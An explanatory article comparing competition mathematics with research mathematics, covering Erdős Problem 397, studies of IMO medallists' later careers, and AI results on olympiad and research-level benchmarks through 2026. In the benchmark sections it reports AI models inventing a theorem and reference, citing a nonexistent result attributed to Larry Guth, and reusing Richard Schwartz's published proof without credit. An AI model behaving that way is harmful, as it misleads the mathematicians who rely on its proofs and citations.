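# The gap between competition problem solving and research mathematics

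## How does a competition problem differ from a research problem?

Competition mathematics means solving set problems within a time limit. Its best-known event is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly world contest for school students. Research mathematics means finding out what nobody yet knows, including choosing the question as well as answering it. In July 2025, language models reached gold-medal scores on that year's IMO problems, which gave the comparison practical importance. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to reason and follow instructions. How much such a score indicates about research depends on how the two kinds of problem differ.

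A research problem is a question that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows the answer to, and it may have no solution that anyone can currently find. An open problem is a research problem that someone has stated publicly and nobody has solved. A posed problem is one that reaches the solver already stated, whether or not anyone knows the answer. Every competition problem is a posed problem, and so is every open problem given to an AI system.

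### Erdős Problem 397

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, was famous for asking questions, some of them very hard and some of them not. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to gather them on a website, because he found it difficult to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had simply forgotten, as Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts. His collection of 1,179 conjectures runs from minor curiosities to central open problems, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

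Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients C(n), the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. For example, C(1) = 2, C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20 and C(4) = 70. Given two groups of whole numbers, all of them different, one can multiply the values of C over each group. Erdős asked whether the two products are equal in only finitely many cases.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a half-page proof that infinitely many pairs of different groups of numbers have equal products of C(n). The proof uses the ratio between neighbouring values, C(n)/C(n−1) = 2(2n−1)/n, which equals 4 − 2/n. For any k from 3 upwards, the first group starts with k and 2k−2, and the second with k−1 and 2k. The first product divided by the second is then (2k−1)²/((4k−1)(4k−3)). Adding a number N to the first group and N−1 to the second makes the products equal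 if C(N)/C(N−1) is the reciprocal of that fraction, which is 4 − 1/(2k−1)². Since C(N)/C(N−1) = 4 − 2/N, N must be 2(2k−1)², which is always a whole number. For k = 3 the groups are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}, and each larger k gives another pair.

Aletheia, a research agent at Google DeepMind, found this solution in December 2025. (An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out many steps.) In January 2026, before DeepMind published the solution, Neel Somani put the question to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and obtained the same family of identities. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then produced a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program checks every logical step of a proof. Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, presented the problem as one of a set of puzzles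 that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

Then somebody noticed the third problem on the first day of the 2012 Chinese team selection test, one of the exams China uses to pick its IMO team. Two users of the Art of Problem Solving forum, yunxiu and littletush (2019), reproduce the text in *China Team Selection Test 2012*. Candidates had to prove that infinitely many pairs of disjoint finite sets make the first product exactly 2012 times the second. This is a variant of Erdős's question with 2012 in place of 1. The two are close, because anyone who has one pair with ratio 2012 can add the groups above for a large k to get another. A poster on the forum had called the problem "too easy". The equation had also come up on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, where Noam Elkies offered a different construction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, an entry in a library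 of formally stated conjectures, leaves open whether his method gives infinitely many solutions.

The same piece of mathematics was an exam question for teenagers and an open problem on a professional's list, and the difference lay in what the solver knew beforehand. The Chinese candidates knew the answer because the examiners told them to prove that infinitely many pairs exist. They also knew that a proof existed, that it was short enough to write out in one sitting, and that it needed only school methods. A reader of Bloom's site knew none of this, and Erdős's wording ("only finitely many") if anything suggested the wrong answer. Knowing that a short elementary proof exists helps a great deal, because it gives the solver a reason to keep manipulating ratios until something cancels. Without that knowledge, a researcher might reasonably suspect that the question needs deep facts about prime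 factors and move on to another problem.

The case also shows how little the label "open" can mean, since a problem may stay on a list for fifty years because nobody has tried to solve it. Feng and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that "open" on Bloom's list means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied.

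### The olympiad format

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) set out the conditions that the Chinese candidates could rely on. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them, an average of an hour and a half per problem. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven, for a maximum total of 42.

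Participating countries propose the problems and must send solutions with them. The proposals should be new to competitions and stay within pre-university mathematics, which in practice means algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A committee draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the six problems and approves the marking schemes before the exam. Experts therefore put a lot of work into making sure that each problem is correct, solvable and markable.

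The contest is still hard. According to the IMO's introduction, only a few of the more than 600 students score full marks, and in some years one or none do. Answers must be complete proofs, though partial progress can earn some credit.

### The stages of research

In research, solving a problem is one stage among several. Liu, who works at Stanford and helps build AI agents for proving theorems, divides the work into a loop of six stages in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

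1. Discovery: noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture that would explain it.
2. Problem solving: proving or disproving the conjecture, or computing an answer.
3. Verification: checking that the solution is correct.
4. Understanding: working out why the proof succeeds, which idea in it is new, and how it connects to other results.
5. Communication: papers, talks and teaching.
6. Application: using the result elsewhere, inside mathematics or outside it.

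An IMO contestant does the second stage and as much of the third and fifth as a convincing written solution requires. The problem committee has already done the discovery. Discovery requires judgement about which questions are worth asking and which results matter. This judgement is often called mathematical taste, and no olympiad paper tests it.

The AI work on Problem 397 followed much the same pattern. Erdős had posed the question decades earlier. Language models solved it, and a formalization (a rewriting of the proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it) verified the solution. People still had to work out how much the result mattered. Feng and colleagues concluded that resolving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality", depending on the problem, and that only expert mathematicians can judge its significance.

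Liu's loop is a rough scheme, and real projects don't always follow its stages in order. For example, a failed proof often changes the conjecture. Others would add later stages, such as what Tao calls canonicalization, the slow process by which a result gets its best proof and natural form and becomes a standard tool.

### What changes outside the exam

Part of the difference is subject matter, since most research problems involve university-level concepts that the IMO leaves out and that take years to learn. But *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?* (Gowers, 2011) argues that there are more fundamental differences unrelated to subject matter. A companion chapter, *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?* (Smirnov, 2011), uses puzzles about numbers and colours arranged on graphs to show the similarities as well. Liu compares competitions to chess, since both have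 fixed rules and a large archive of past play to learn from, and lists five ways research differs from this.

Unlike a competition problem, a research problem has no set list of permitted methods and no guarantee of a solution. Existing techniques may be too weak to solve it, and the standard axioms may not even settle it. For example, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The problem can also be misstated. Feng and colleagues describe Problem 75, which Bloom copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Experts later realised that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. Nor has a jury checked that a research problem is new. The longest and most arduous part of the DeepMind team's project was finding out whether their correct solutions were already in print and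 whether they answered the question Erdős had meant.

The lack of a guaranteed solution matters more when each attempt takes longer. A mathematician can lose a year on a hopeless question. Feng and colleagues took eight days to run Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's list, so getting nowhere on most of them mattered little, although people then had to sift through the output.

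Olympiad training works because the methods used on old problems recur in new ones. Liu writes that in research, a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next, which may need a brand new idea. This is a practitioner's judgement, unsupported by measurement, and there are exceptions. Liu describes Erdős Problem 728 as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods. The claim is probably truest of problems that experts have already worked on, because they would have solved any that the usual methods could solve.

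Research problems take much longer to solve than competition problems. In a July 2025 comment reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, contrasted the hour and a half allowed for an IMO problem with the months or years that high-quality research takes. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University compared nine hours for the competition with nine years for research in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Length matters because errors compound. If each step of an argument independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, ten steps all hold about 90 per cent of the time, and two hundred steps about 13 per cent. This calculation is too pessimistic, since mathematicians go back and repair mistakes, but it shows why a wrong lemma early on can, as Liu warns, waste everything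 built on it.

Contestants get more feedback than researchers do in training, where they can attempt hundreds of problems from past exams with known solutions and have each attempt marked soon afterwards. During the exam itself, they get no more than a researcher does. A researcher with a partial result often cannot tell whether it is a step towards the theorem or a dead end, and may wait a long time for anyone to confirm that a long proof is right.

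This difference matters for AI because developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works best with a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute reliably, for example by checking that an answer matches or that Lean accepts a proof. Competition problems are easy to score this way, but nobody has a program that reliably scores whether a half-finished idea is promising. Litt's list of obstacles to autonomous research included unclear rewards, long context, long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

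Journals print finished proofs but leave out most of the failed attempts and the intuition that led to the attempt that worked, and some of what they print is wrong. Specialists share much of the rest among themselves as folklore, meaning results, methods and warnings that are unwritten or hard to find in print. Even published results are poorly connected to each other. Feng and colleagues found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős Problem 1089, apparently without its authors realizing it. Liu adds that the research frontier is by definition missing from an AI system's training data, so the system has to learn as it works.

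These differences matter more in some parts of mathematics than in others. Liu describes combinatorics as heavy on technique, with no single central theme. The geometric Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics, is heavy on theory and follows a guiding vision. Low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes in few dimensions, relies on pictures, and some of its arguments are hard to write down rigorously. Liu thinks it is unclear whether ability in one area carries over to another, for people or for models. Combinatorics and number theory are IMO subjects, and Erdős was a leading figure in both. An AI system that solves Erdős problems is therefore doing research in the fields closest to the olympiad, and its record there is weaker evidence of how well it would do in topology or the Langlands program.

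## Do olympiad medallists become strong research mathematicians?

Contests and research could differ in all of these ways and still draw on the same ability. Researchers can check this in people by finding out what became of those who did well in contests. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) follows the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. The two economists treat the IMO score as a measure of talent, meaning a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whether innate or gained through practice.

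### What became of the contestants

Agarwal and Gaule took names and scores from the IMO's website and looked for each person in two databases. They used the volunteer-run Mathematics Genealogy Project to find doctorates in mathematics, and the American Mathematical Society's MathSciNet to find papers and citations up to 2015. They also noted who had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), where an invitation to speak is an honour. For people who competed in several years, they used their last year.

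The average score was 16 out of 42. Controlling for country and year, they estimated how much each extra point added to the chance of later success. They then repeated the analysis, separating points on the two hardest problems, numbers 3 and 6, from points on the other four. The last three columns below are in percentage points.

| Later achievement | Share of all contestants | Added by each point | Each point on problems 1, 2, 4, 5 | Each point on problems 3, 6 |
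|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 21.9% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 6.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Speaker at the ICM | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A contestant who scored ten points more than another from the same country was about ten percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point was also associated with 2.6 per cent more papers and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were more strongly associated with every outcome, although none of these differences is large compared with its margin of error. A score is still a poor guide to any one person's career, because score, year and country together account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in who earned a doctorate.

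A tougher test is to compare medallists with people who had already shown research promise in some other way. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists, all with doctorates in mathematics, with about 89,000 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. About 9,000 of those people had graduated from the top ten departments. The medallists published more and were cited more than even the top-ten graduates, but the largest differences were in ICM invitations and Fields Medals. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

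The figure of fifty is rough, because the sample has only 145 gold medallists and a single Fields Medal changes their rate by 0.7 percentage points. The Fields Medal also has an age limit of about forty, which may favour people who develop early, as olympiad contestants do by definition. Still, the medallists' lead in papers and citations does not depend on the prize.

### Does the medal itself help?

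A high score might help a career even if it measures nothing that matters in research. For example, a medal looks good on a university application and might persuade a teenager to stay in mathematics. In an online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule tested this with a regression discontinuity design based on the IMO's medal cut-offs. Medals depend only on total points, and nobody knows the cut-offs during the exam. In 2000, for instance, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Contestants one point apart have nearly the same ability, so if the medal itself matters, later success should jump at the cut-off instead of rising smoothly with the score.

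They pooled the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs and estimated that just clearing one raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 28 per cent. The standard error was 2.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of three points to a rise of six. The estimates for papers and citations were also close to zero and imprecise. At the bronze cut-off alone, people who had just won a medal were 11 points less likely to earn a doctorate than people who had just missed one, but this is probably noise. Too few contestants were near the gold cut-off for its estimate to be informative.

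This is modest evidence that the medal itself doesn't cause the later success. It doesn't settle whether olympiad training does, because two contestants on either side of a cut-off have usually trained for similar lengths of time. Years of solving hard problems might make people better at research, or the people who train for years might have gone into research anyway.

### The same score in rich and poor countries

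The same IMO score predicts less research output for contestants from poorer countries. In the 2020 study, contestants from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, whose average rate was 26 per cent. Agarwal and Gaule also report 34 per cent fewer papers and 56 per cent fewer citations, but these figures are unconverted coefficients on a logarithmic scale, and converting them gives about 29 and 43 per cent. They found no sign that the shortfall arose because these contestants had gone into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry. They estimate that if all contestants had produced at the high-income rate, IMO alumni as a whole would have had about 10 per cent more papers and 17 per cent more citations.

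Weaker universities and the pull of better-paid work are obvious explanations. Agarwal and Gaule also consider the possibility that contestants from poorer countries train harder for the IMO because they have more to gain from it, in which case they would have less mathematical ability at any given score. However, richer countries presumably have better training camps and materials, which would have the opposite effect. The data can't settle the question, but it is important for what follows that two people with the same score may differ in ability.

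Training can raise competition scores. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries, all nominated by their national olympiad organisations, to an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics or to independent study. Among those who later competed at the IMO, the students assigned to the course did better on the combinatorics problems. This comparison is less secure than one across the whole trial, because the students who reached the IMO are a selected subgroup and the course may have influenced who got there.

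### Many leaders are medallists, but few medallists are leaders

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the question to the international olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology, and to 126 scientific awards, including the Nobel Prizes. They matched 37,244 past contestants to about 2,100 people who had won at least one of the awards between 2010 and 2023. Olympiad alumni made up 5 per cent of the winners, and most of them had competed in the IMO. IMO alumni won 12.6 per cent of the mathematics prizes. They also won 11 prizes in other subjects, more than alumni of either the physics or the informatics olympiad won in total. One winner came from the chemistry olympiad and none from the biology olympiad.

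One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists. Among the undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities, Caltech's had the highest rate, at one in 862. In a September 2025 version, Agarwal and colleagues put the gold medallists' rate at 3 in 100 and the olympiad share of the most prestigious prizes at 10 per cent. The figures differ so much between versions that they are best treated as orders of magnitude.

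In the 2024 figures, one in 56 IMO gold medallists won a prize, compared with an average of about 24 per 100,000 graduates across the ten universities. At those rates, a group of 1,000 medallists and 100,000 graduates would include 18 prize winners from the medallists and 24 from the graduates. The medallists would make up 1 per cent of the group but 43 per cent of its prize winners. Medallists can therefore be common among prize winners even though most of them, 982 of the 1,000 in this example, have not won a prize.

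The comparison probably favours the medallists, because the university counts appear to include undergraduates in every subject, many of whom never considered a career in science. But some of the 982 may still win an award.

Prize lists leave out most medallists' careers. Of the 2,785 people who won IMO medals between 1986 and 2005, at least 1,689 earned a doctorate in some subject. By 2023, about 1,080 had academic careers, 788 of them in mathematics departments. Among those with known jobs outside academia, more than half worked with computers, including 91 at Google. These figures may slightly overstate how successful medallists are, because successful people are easier to find online.

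### Selection and restricted range

Everyone at the IMO has come through national selection. In a group made up only of high scorers, the differences in score are small, and interest, money, luck and good supervisors explain more of who succeeds. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If contest ability and research ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across a whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.18 among the top 1 per cent in contest ability, although the underlying relationship is the same. So the weak prediction for individual contestants doesn't show that the two abilities are nearly unrelated. The restriction at the IMO is milder than in this example, because the best six students in a small country may be far weaker than the best six in China, and scores in the sample range from 0 to 42.

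Selection also keeps people out. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 48 per cent of the contestants in the 2020 study and 64 per cent of the gold medallists. Women have historically made up less than 10 per cent of IMO contestants. Some people dislike timed competition or come to mathematics later. Agarwal and Gaule state that nobody needs a high IMO score, or any IMO score, to become a successful mathematician.

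### Wiles and Chen

Many mathematicians insist that contests and research are different occupations. Andrew Wiles told contestants so at the closing ceremonies of the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad in Washington, where his audience included about five hundred students, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *2001 IMO address by Andrew Wiles*. He was speaking from experience, having become fascinated by Fermat's Last Theorem at ten and reported his proof in 1994 after a long struggle, as Highfield recounts in *Sir Andrew Wiles on the struggle & beauty of mathematics*.

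*What advice would you give to young people starting out in math*, a collection of mathematicians' remarks, reprints part of a speech in which Andrew Wiles said that research differs from contests in scale and novelty. He compared moving from contests to research to moving from a sprint to a marathon, and thought it tested character as much as stamina. He also called creating new mathematics "a quite different occupation from solving problems in a contest", because researchers don't know for sure what to prove or whether it is true. In the same collection, the Fields medallist William Thurston compared contests to spelling bees. He said good spelling has some connection with good writing, but the champion speller may write badly and some fine writers can't spell.

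Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, agrees that contests and research are different but wishes people would stop saying so. He noticed that people usually said it when somebody had just done very well in a contest, and that it belittled them. Nobody tells a table tennis champion that table tennis isn't tennis, and he thinks the confusion over contests comes from the word "math", which researchers have claimed for their own work, so that contests look like a lesser version of it. He values olympiads for other reasons, such as the friends students make and the chance to work hard at something they may fail at. After readers objected, he conceded that the remark does help students whose parents steer them away from mathematics because of low contest scores.

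Chen and Wiles therefore disagree about very little. Chen objects to how people use a fact that both accept, but he goes further than the evidence allows when he writes that both sides agree contests and research "are not so correlated". Gold medallists have fifty times the usual chance of a Fields Medal, even compared with graduates of the best departments. That is good evidence that contest and research ability go together, though table tennis and tennis may be unrelated skills. Contests and research can feel completely different to the people who do them and still reward many of the same traits.

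Mathematicians tend to underrate the connection between olympiad medals and research success, partly because they judge it from colleagues who have all succeeded at research. Those without medals must have had other strengths to get that far, so contest skill can look almost irrelevant among professionals even if it helped many of them enter the profession.

### What a score indicates in a machine

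Language models have also achieved gold-medal scores since July 2025. The evidence about human medallists doesn't automatically apply to them, because it depends on how people achieve their scores.

Teenagers have had only a few years to practise, limited by school and sleep. When two students have practised about equally, much of the difference between their scores reflects how quickly they learn, how well they reason about unfamiliar problems and how long they persist. Research draws on the same traits, so the score is an indirect sign of research ability. It mainly indicates future ability, because few gold medallists can do research at eighteen, and those who later do so first spend years learning the subject. Of the contestants who earned mathematics doctorates, 90 per cent had done so within 13 years of their last IMO.

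A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a language model on thousands of contest problems. This might improve the model's general reasoning. Alternatively, the model might learn a huge stock of contest techniques and how to spot which one applies, and have much less of the general ability that a human needs to reach the same score. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these happened. Agarwal and Gaule's worry about contestants who train harder is a milder form of this problem, since no teenager in their sample trained on anything like this scale.

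A machine's olympiad score would indicate research ability if the score came from abilities that carry over to research. One sign of this would be that the system does about as well on problems unlike those in its training, such as problems in university-level subjects or ones that need arguments many times longer than an olympiad solution. The system would also need some equivalent of what a medallist learns in the decade after the contest, either by learning a new field as it works or through further training that its developers know how to provide. Neither condition is necessary for a research problem that resembles a contest problem, as Erdős Problem 397 did, and contest skill may be enough to solve it.

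The most direct evidence would be a version of the 2020 study that measured many AI systems on both contests and research and checked whether the systems that did better at contests also did better at research. Restriction of range would limit that study too, because IMO scores can't distinguish the leading systems once they all score close to 42.

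## How far did AI research results lag behind competition results?

Without such a study, one can compare the date when AI systems reached a given score in contests with the date when they did about as well on tests built from research mathematics. The delay was a little over a year for problems that a mathematician had already posed and solved, with a solution of at most a dozen pages.

### Olympiad scores in 2024 and 2025

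In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the IMO's six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, they worked under easier conditions than the students. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof also had several days instead of nine hours.

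Almost no contestant solved Problem 6, but Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found AlphaProof's solution uninteresting. The problem describes a function with a certain property and asks for a proof that it has another. People solve it by proving general facts about such functions. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. The two problems it missed were in combinatorics, and neither seemed to have a solution of this kind.

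A year later, two general-purpose language models, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model, did better. Each solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. IMO coordinators certified Google's score, according to Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) in *RIEMANN-BENCH*. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its model's proofs. The organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had helped, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40 per cent on the same problems in tests by *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on newly released contests.

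### Did the 2025 medals reveal anything new?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 IMO happened to have the wrong mix of problems for measuring progress. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, the five problems that the models solved are rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. Problem 6 is rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems have reached since 2000.

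AI systems had already solved harder problems than any of the five. Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, a contest that helps select the American team, and AlphaProof had solved a Problem 6 rated 40. New ability would have shown up on problems rated between about 30 and 50, but the 2025 contest had no such problems.

Epoch AI found no reason in the proofs to change its mind. Problem 3, the hardest of the five, can be solved by substituting prime numbers into the given condition, which is an obvious thing to try. On Problem 1, a geometric observation lets a person finish the key step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. The naive answer of 4,048 is wrong, and no language model found the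 right answer or a proof of it.

Epoch AI saw a gain in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs in ordinary prose without a logical gap, although no program can check such proofs.

The argument is right about the hardest problems these models could solve, but the result was more surprising than it implies. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Its main forecast was that solving three problems would be a good result for language models. Problem 3 was unusually easy, which explains only part of the error. Reliability also matters more in research than in a contest, because research arguments are longer.

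### Full marks in 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, announced their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organisers for marking. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked both companies' solutions, which makes these the best-supported claims of the year.

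Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported full marks for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but according to Jurnalul, AI agents did the marking. Unofficial marks can differ a lot. Das reported the full 42 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3, while *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the coding-tool company Cline, gave it 35. The same test gave 42 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By either set of marks, the best systems are now at or near the maximum.

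### Research-level tests with a single answer

Some research-level tests have problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, which a program can check. Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI released one such test, Riemann-Bench, in April 2026. Its 25 problems come from the research of professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates, who often took weeks to solve them. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was added to the test.

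Seven models each tried every problem 100 times, with search and coding tools and no limit on reasoning length. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were right in 6 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.2 was right in 2 per cent. Models of the same generation solved nearly every problem on the AIME, an American school contest with short answers.

Garre and colleagues describe in detail how a model failed on one problem. The problem asks how many structures of a certain type can be built from Hahn series, which are infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. An expert estimated that the problem would take 40 to 50 hours to solve. The model recast it in terms of an irrelevant theory, invented a classification theorem and a reference for it, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which is wrong by orders of magnitude.

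These scores are low partly because the team revised or dropped problems that were too easy. The problems are also private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from judging how typical of research they are. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of the model that scored 2 per cent, had solved Erdős Problem 397 three months earlier, so "research-level" mathematics varies widely in difficulty.

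Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test run by Epoch AI, cover a longer period. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Garre and colleagues cite a score of 48 per cent for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built from several agents. QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved.

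The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. The tier opened with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced them with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the key make scores too low, so the correction may account for some of the rise from 5 per cent to nearly 98, but probably not most of it.

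### First Proof

A correct final answer can come from a faulty argument, and mathematicians care mostly about the argument. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, therefore requires proofs. Its contributors take the problems from their own work and have solved them, but have not yet published the solutions. Many of the problems are lemmas, small results used to prove larger ones.

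The first round, in February 2026, gave the public a week to try ten problems with any AI system. It has no official scores, because the organisers set no rules and graded nothing. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, and it was often unclear how much people had helped the AI systems.

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning any error was so easy to fix that the referee wouldn't need to see the correction. *Nature* called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data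 and formal grading by mathematicians.

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a language model many times and combine its outputs. A third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems, and First Proof (2026) published the results. The table shows how many of the ten problems each system solved and the cost of the whole run. It covers all four June systems and three of the five October systems, omitting Anthropic's Siege and an academic harness called MerLean.

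| System | Main language model | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra | 6 ($3,186) | 9 ($1,888) |
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra | 5 ($117) | 7 ($36) |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 ($4,799) | did not enter |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 ($1,014) | did not enter |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | did not enter | 0 (about $2,000) |

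ProofCouncil would probably have scored 7 in June if OpenAI's servers had not failed while it was working on Problem 6, which GPT-5.5 Pro solved alone. First Proof's comparison between the rounds also implies a score of 7. Technical faults disrupted Momus too. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems in June.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked for four or five months on the project that produced Problem 6, a question about lattices, which GPT-5.5 Pro solved for $11. Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains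 no such theorem.

The systems did best when a similar proof already existed. Three of them solved Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands by adapting his published proof of a related conjecture, in places line by line, and none gave him proper credit. But some of the systems' arguments were new. ProofCouncil answered a question about random processes that had taken three specialists four or five weeks, using a different proof from theirs and proving a slightly stronger intermediate result. The referees also noticed that many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step too briefly.

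The October results strengthen the case that the improvement is real. The page limit for contributors' proofs had risen from five in February to eight in June and twelve in October, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the new scoring deducted marks for wrong answers. Even so, every problem was solved by at least one system.

Kimi K3 scored at least 35 on the July olympiad in both unofficial tests, but every solution it produced for the October research problems contained major errors. This result comes from one model in one harness. A better harness might have helped, although GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the same problems without one.

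### Estimating the lag

The table below pairs each contest result with research-level tests on which AI systems later scored about the same percentage or higher. The exception is Riemann-Bench, where the best score is still far lower.

| Contest result | Research-level result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 28/42, July 2024 | First Proof: 6 or 7 of 10, June 2026 | 23 months |
| 35/42, July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
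| 35/42, July 2025 | First Proof: 9 of 10, October 2026 | 15 months |
| 35/42, July 2025 | Riemann-Bench: 6%, April 2026 | more than 9 months |
| 42/42, July 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%, September 2026 | 2 months |

The lag seems to shrink from two years to two months, but the two-month figure is close to meaningless because the IMO takes place only once a year. A system capable of full marks could have existed at any time after July 2025, so the true lag could be anywhere from two to fourteen months. Research-level tests are also infrequent, and some system may have been able to solve nine of First Proof's problems months before October, which would make the lag shorter.

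The comparison also mixes public and private systems. Unreleased models won the 2025 gold medals, whereas The FAS Current, a Harvard news site, reports that First Proof turned down offers to test companies' internal models. DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems in November 2025. Counting from then, public systems took about eleven months to reach nine out of ten on First Proof. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because the olympiad solutions had been online for four months by November and could have helped the model.

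Equal percentages also don't mean equal achievements. Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores, finished formalization projects and claims about open problems are different kinds of achievement and don't belong on a single scale. Test designers also choose problems with current models in mind. First Proof's contributors, for example, tried their June problems on several models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten chosen problems within the 30 minutes allowed. Scores on such a test start low however capable current models are. A reasonable estimate of the lag for short problems with known solutions is about a year, give or take several months. Riemann-Bench suggests a longer lag for some kinds of problem, but its April scores predate GPT-6 Astra and can't show how long.

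### What the tests leave out

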